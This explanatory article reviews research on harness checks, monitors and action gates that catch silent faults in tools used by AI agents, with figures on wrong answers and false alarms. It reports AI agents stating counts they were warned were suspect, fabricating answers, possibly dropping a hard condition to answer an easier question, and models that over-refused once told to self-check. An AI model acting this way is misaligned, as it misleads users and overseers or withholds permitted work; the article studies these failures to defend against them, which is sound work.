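SilentGuard also checks the results of requests that the service has accepted. Dip and colleagues first examined 15 public research services, including gene and literature databases, and found a silent fault in 11. Ten of them ignored a plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records, 691 times the correct 4,225. Some services returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error, and three dropped a filter if its value contained a typo. The researchers made these mistakes on purpose, so the 11 in 15 figure doesn't measure how often agents' requests go wrong.

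To catch an ignored filter, SilentGuard uses an invariant called the count identity. Every record that meets condition A either meets condition B or does not, so

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of records the service reports. Suppose that 120 records meet A, and that 45 of them also meet B:

| Request | Working service | Service that ignores B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 120 |
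| A and B | 45 | 120 |
| A and not B | 75 | 120 |
| Sum of the last two | 120 | 240 |

The agent asked only for "A and B", and 120 is a believable answer. The harness sends the other two requests itself and detects that 240 does not equal 120. The check works without information about what caused the fault, like WMATA's three-second rule for trains.

The harness has to repeat the test for every condition, because testing B doesn't reveal whether the service ignores A. Suppose 150 of the catalogue's 400 records meet B. A service that ignores A returns 150 for "A and B", 250 for "A and not B" and 400 for A alone. The first two counts add up to the third, so the test of B passes. Testing A exposes the fault, because "A and B" and "not A and B" both return 150, and their sum of 300 is twice the count for B alone. Each condition requires two extra requests.

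The identity assumes that every record has an entry for B. If 5 of the 120 records have a blank field, a database may leave them out of both counts, giving 45 + 70 = 115 and a false alarm. The identity held in all 25 live queries the researchers tried, but blank and reused fields are common in old business software, so someone would have to test the identity on each system before relying on it.

Other tools allow other invariants, which Dip and colleagues call exact checks. If the agent asks for a list, the harness can confirm that every record meets the filter, that none appears twice and that the number of records matches the total the service reports. If an agent had read only 100 of a customer's 340 unpaid invoices, the last check would catch the error, provided the billing program reported the total. The harness can also compare a request with the service's published list of parameters,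 or change a filter's value and see whether the count changes.

Where no exact check exists, SilentGuard uses learned checks, which are patterns found in earlier correct results, such as the price always being positive. A learned check can be wrong because a correct result may break the pattern.

### When SilentGuard releases, warns or withholds

The harness handles each result as follows:

1. If the result passes every check, the harness releases it to the agent unchanged.
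2. If it fails, the harness sends the same request once more and releases the new result if that passes.
3. If the new result also fails an exact check, the harness withholds the value and tells the agent that it could not verify it.
4. If only a learned check failed, the harness leaves the value visible and adds a warning that names the problem and any other tools that could do the same step.

A check can withhold a result only if its estimated false-alarm rate is 1 per cent or less. Otherwise it gives a warning. For a learned check that held in *n* correct examples, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so the check needs at least 98 examples before it can withhold a result. In the experiments, no learned check had more than 52, which gives an estimate of 1/54, or 1.85 per cent, so the learned checks gave warnings and only the exact checks withheld results.

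For tasks that ask for a count, the harness also accepts a final answer only if the count passed the checks. After two rejections, it returns an answer that the count cannot be determined. The accepted count must come from a request with at least as many conditions as any other request the agent made. Otherwise, an agent could drop a troublesome condition and report a verified answer to an easier question.

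Sending every request twice is simpler than SilentGuard and worked better on faults that disappeared after one or two calls, but it didn't help with faults that repeated. It also repeated actions such as bookings and payments 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard, so a harness should have much stricter limits on retrying actions than on rereading data.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

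Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard mainly on a catalogue of 400 invented records. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions, and the faulty service gave the same wrong reply however often they asked. The table gives the averages for seven open-weight models:

| Arrangement | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
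| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone achieved little, although the agents noticed it. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They gave the number anyway, as the Qwen models often did after noting a conflict in their reasoning. The task wording may have encouraged this, because it required a count and offered no alternative. That would explain why permission to abstain made such a difference.

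Permission to abstain did not help without evidence from the check. When agents were told to distrust tools and allowed to abstain, but given no evidence about the particular result, 73.3 per cent of answers were wrong. When they had both permission and the evidence, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0 to 59 per cent, depending on the model. When the harness withheld the value, the share was no higher than 4 per cent for any model.

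A separate comparison used another AI model as a judge of each result and varied what the judge could read and what its verdict did:

| What the judge could read | Wrong answers if it advised the agent | Wrong answers if the harness blocked what it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| These and the results of the count checks | 71.2% | 6.1% |

This is good evidence that enforcement needs to rely on a real test. A judge that reads only the request and reply cannot tell a false 120 from a true one, so blocking results based on its verdict stops very few false counts.

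The guard also helped three OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 family, which gave wrong counts in 59 to 89 per cent of faulted runs without it and in at most 1.4 per cent with it. Telling the models to run the count checks themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5 per cent, but their accuracy in runs without faults fell from 92.1 to 20.4 per cent, apparently because they refused to answer. The researchers ran these tests on a company's internal platform and could not release the logs, so outsiders cannot check why accuracy fell.

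Warnings can be more useful when the agent has another tool to try. *Outcome Monitors* tested learned checks that attach a warning and a list of alternative tools to a suspect result. Four models completed 28.1 per cent of difficult multi-step tasks with the warnings and 10.9 per cent without them. When the researchers removed the list of tools from the warning, the measured gain disappeared. In the catalogue experiment, no other tool could supply the true count, so a warning could only lead the agent to give up.

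### The cost in unanswered tasks

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by leaving questions unanswered. Under faults it gave no count 95.8 per cent of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. Most of that loss probably comes from one type of fault, in which the service mishandled only the word "not". The agent's original count was usually right in those cases, but the harness withheld it because its own test requests failed.

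How much this matters depends on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues calculated the results for a service that is faulty in a quarter of runs. SilentGuard would answer 67 per cent of tasks, with 3.3 per cent of those answers wrong, while an unguarded agent would answer 90 per cent, with 24.6 per cent wrong. In 1,000 tasks that is roughly:

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
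| No guard | 679 | 221 | 100 |
| SilentGuard | 648 | 22 | 330 |

With the guard, the agent gives about 199 fewer wrong answers and about 31 fewer correct ones. This is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does very little harm, but someone still has to deal with 230 more unanswered tasks.

The researchers also tried having the harness repair a failed count by calculating it another way. This gave the correct count in 57.3 per cent of runs with the faults they had designed it for. On six new types of fault, 49 of its repairs were wrong but labelled as verified, so a user could not have told them from the correct ones.

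Agents recovered much better when the harness could identify their mistake for them. In a test on nine real services, the researchers gave agents documentation with one filter misnamed. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 per cent and raised correct ones from 3.5 to 69.5 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing requests with the published parameters, a check that did as well on its own. The harness rejected the wrong name, and the agent rewrote its request. That check could not help when the documentation had the right name but the wrong date format. In that case, SilentGuard left 20 per cent of answers wrong and 77 per cent of questions unanswered.

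### Faults that pass the checks

A fault can make a count wrong and still satisfy the identity. Suppose 120 records meet A, including 45 in batch 1 and 15 in batch 10. If a search for "batch_1" also matches "batch_10", the service returns 60 for the batch and 60 for everything else, which still add up to 120. On the six new types of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, and all the remaining errors came from faults that satisfied the identity.

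The researchers also built a service that inflated its counts and adjusted its other replies to match. The full set of checks caught 2.8 per cent of the false counts. An old copy of a database would cause the same problem without any deception, because its counts also agree with one another.

The checks also cannot test a condition that the agent never sends. Li and colleagues asked agents to find certified pre-owned cars through a service whose documentation mentioned only "used or new". In all 23 attempts, the agents searched for used cars without specifying certification, and the service returned a plausible list that correctly matched the search.

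Many business lookups may have no exact check. Dip and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 public services and found that an exact check was possible for all 43 search and list operations, but for only 5 of the 16 operations that fetched a single record. A customer's balance is usually a single record. A check could compare it with the opening balance plus invoices minus payments, if the old program makes those figures available.

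### Checking the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that compares the agent's final answer with what its tools returned. Ordinary code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A second AI model then checks whether the answer addresses the question. If the answer fails a check, the agent may revise it once. After any visible error, the second model also follows the agent's work and can suggest a different approach.

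The monitor cut fabricated answers from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent and raised correct ones from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. Using code was important. In an earlier version, the second model simply judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. It never intervened in 224 of those 324 runs, because incomplete data produces no error for it to detect. Its arithmetic check would also accept the $32,000 revenue total, which matched the rows the agent had received. Comparing an answer with the tool results can catch a figure the agent invented, but not a false figure the tool returned.

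### Gates on actions

A check can also run when the agent tries to change something. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four gates on simulated airline customer service. A gate is a short program that reads a proposed action and the current database, then allows or rejects the action under a fixed rule. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that company policy forbade, so 78 per cent of the failures by an agent using GPT-4o mini left the database wrong without an error message.

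The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger repeat of the experiment found almost the same gain. Nearly all of the improvement came from the gate on cancellations. An audit found that all 161 of that gate's rejections were right, but 40 of the 42 rejections by the gate on baggage changes were wrong. A fixed rule gives the same decision every time, even if it is badly written.

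Reddy and colleagues' gates protect mainly against the agent's own mistakes, but they also helped in one task where a customer lied to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it succeeded at most once in 16. The gate worked because it relied on the booking record instead of what the customer said. If the booking record were false, the gate would still apply its rule to it.

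The gates do not ensure that the agent finds a permitted way to finish. In one task, the agent repeatedly hit the same rejection and failed all five attempts. The gates are also not fail-safe, because the harness lets an action through if the gate's program crashes. The researchers chose this to avoid blocking valid requests by accident, which is reasonable in a benchmark. For refunds or deletions, an owner would probably want a broken gate to stop the action.

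### False alarms when faults are rare

A check that performs well in an experiment may give mostly false alarms in use, because experiments contain many more faults than ordinary work does. The AI judge in Dip and colleagues' study, when it could read the results of the count checks, flagged 82.4 per cent of faulted runs and 13.9 per cent of clean ones. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 runs are faulty. The judge would flag about 82 of them, along with 1,376 of the 9,900 clean runs. The share of flags that are right is

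82 ÷ (82 + 1,376) = 0.056, or about 6 per cent.

In the experiment, six in every seven runs had a fault. At that rate, about 97 per cent of the same judge's flags would be right.

*Outcome Monitors* reports a much lower false-alarm rate for its learned checks, which flagged 79.6 per cent of faulty tool results and 1.39 per cent of clean ones. The table applies the same arithmetic to both:

| Share of cases with a fault | Flags that are right, AI judge | Flags that are right, learned checks |
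|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% | 95% |
| 10% | 40% | 86% |
| 1% | 6% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |

The comparison is only illustrative, because the two methods were tested on different tasks and faults. The learned checks did well on faults that their rules could express. On faults modelled on real incidents, they caught only 6 of 27 cases in which the false value appeared in plausible text. When Dip and colleagues tried them on false counts, the checks fired more often on clean runs (6.2 per cent) than on faulted ones (3.5 per cent).

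Small false-alarm rates also add up over a long task. If an agent receives 20 correct results and each has an independent 1.39 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9861²⁰, or about 24 per cent. Withholding a value at each alarm would needlessly stop about a quarter of such tasks. This supports SilentGuard's rule that a learned check should only warn until it has a long record of being right.

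An exact check raises no false alarms if its assumptions hold. The count identity raised none in 36 fault-free tasks, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. The main reason to trust the check is the logic of the identity, and the main threats are blank fields and changing totals, which break its assumptions. A company could run the check for a few weeks without letting it withhold anything, and count how often it flags results that staff know to be correct.

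### Enforcement and automatic train protection

Withholding a value from the agent resembles automatic train protection (ATP). Warning the agent is more like Britain's Automatic Warning System, because the agent, like the driver, can acknowledge the warning and carry on.

ATP could not prevent the Fort Totten collision because it relied on a false report from a track circuit. SilentGuard sends its test requests to the same service that gave the original result, so an outdated database can supply both the false value and the figures that seem to confirm it. Sending more requests to the same database would not prevent this common-cause failure.

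A record from another source, such as a bank's list of payments or a physical stock count, can help block a false result. The record must actually be independent, which the Post Office's Credence database was not.
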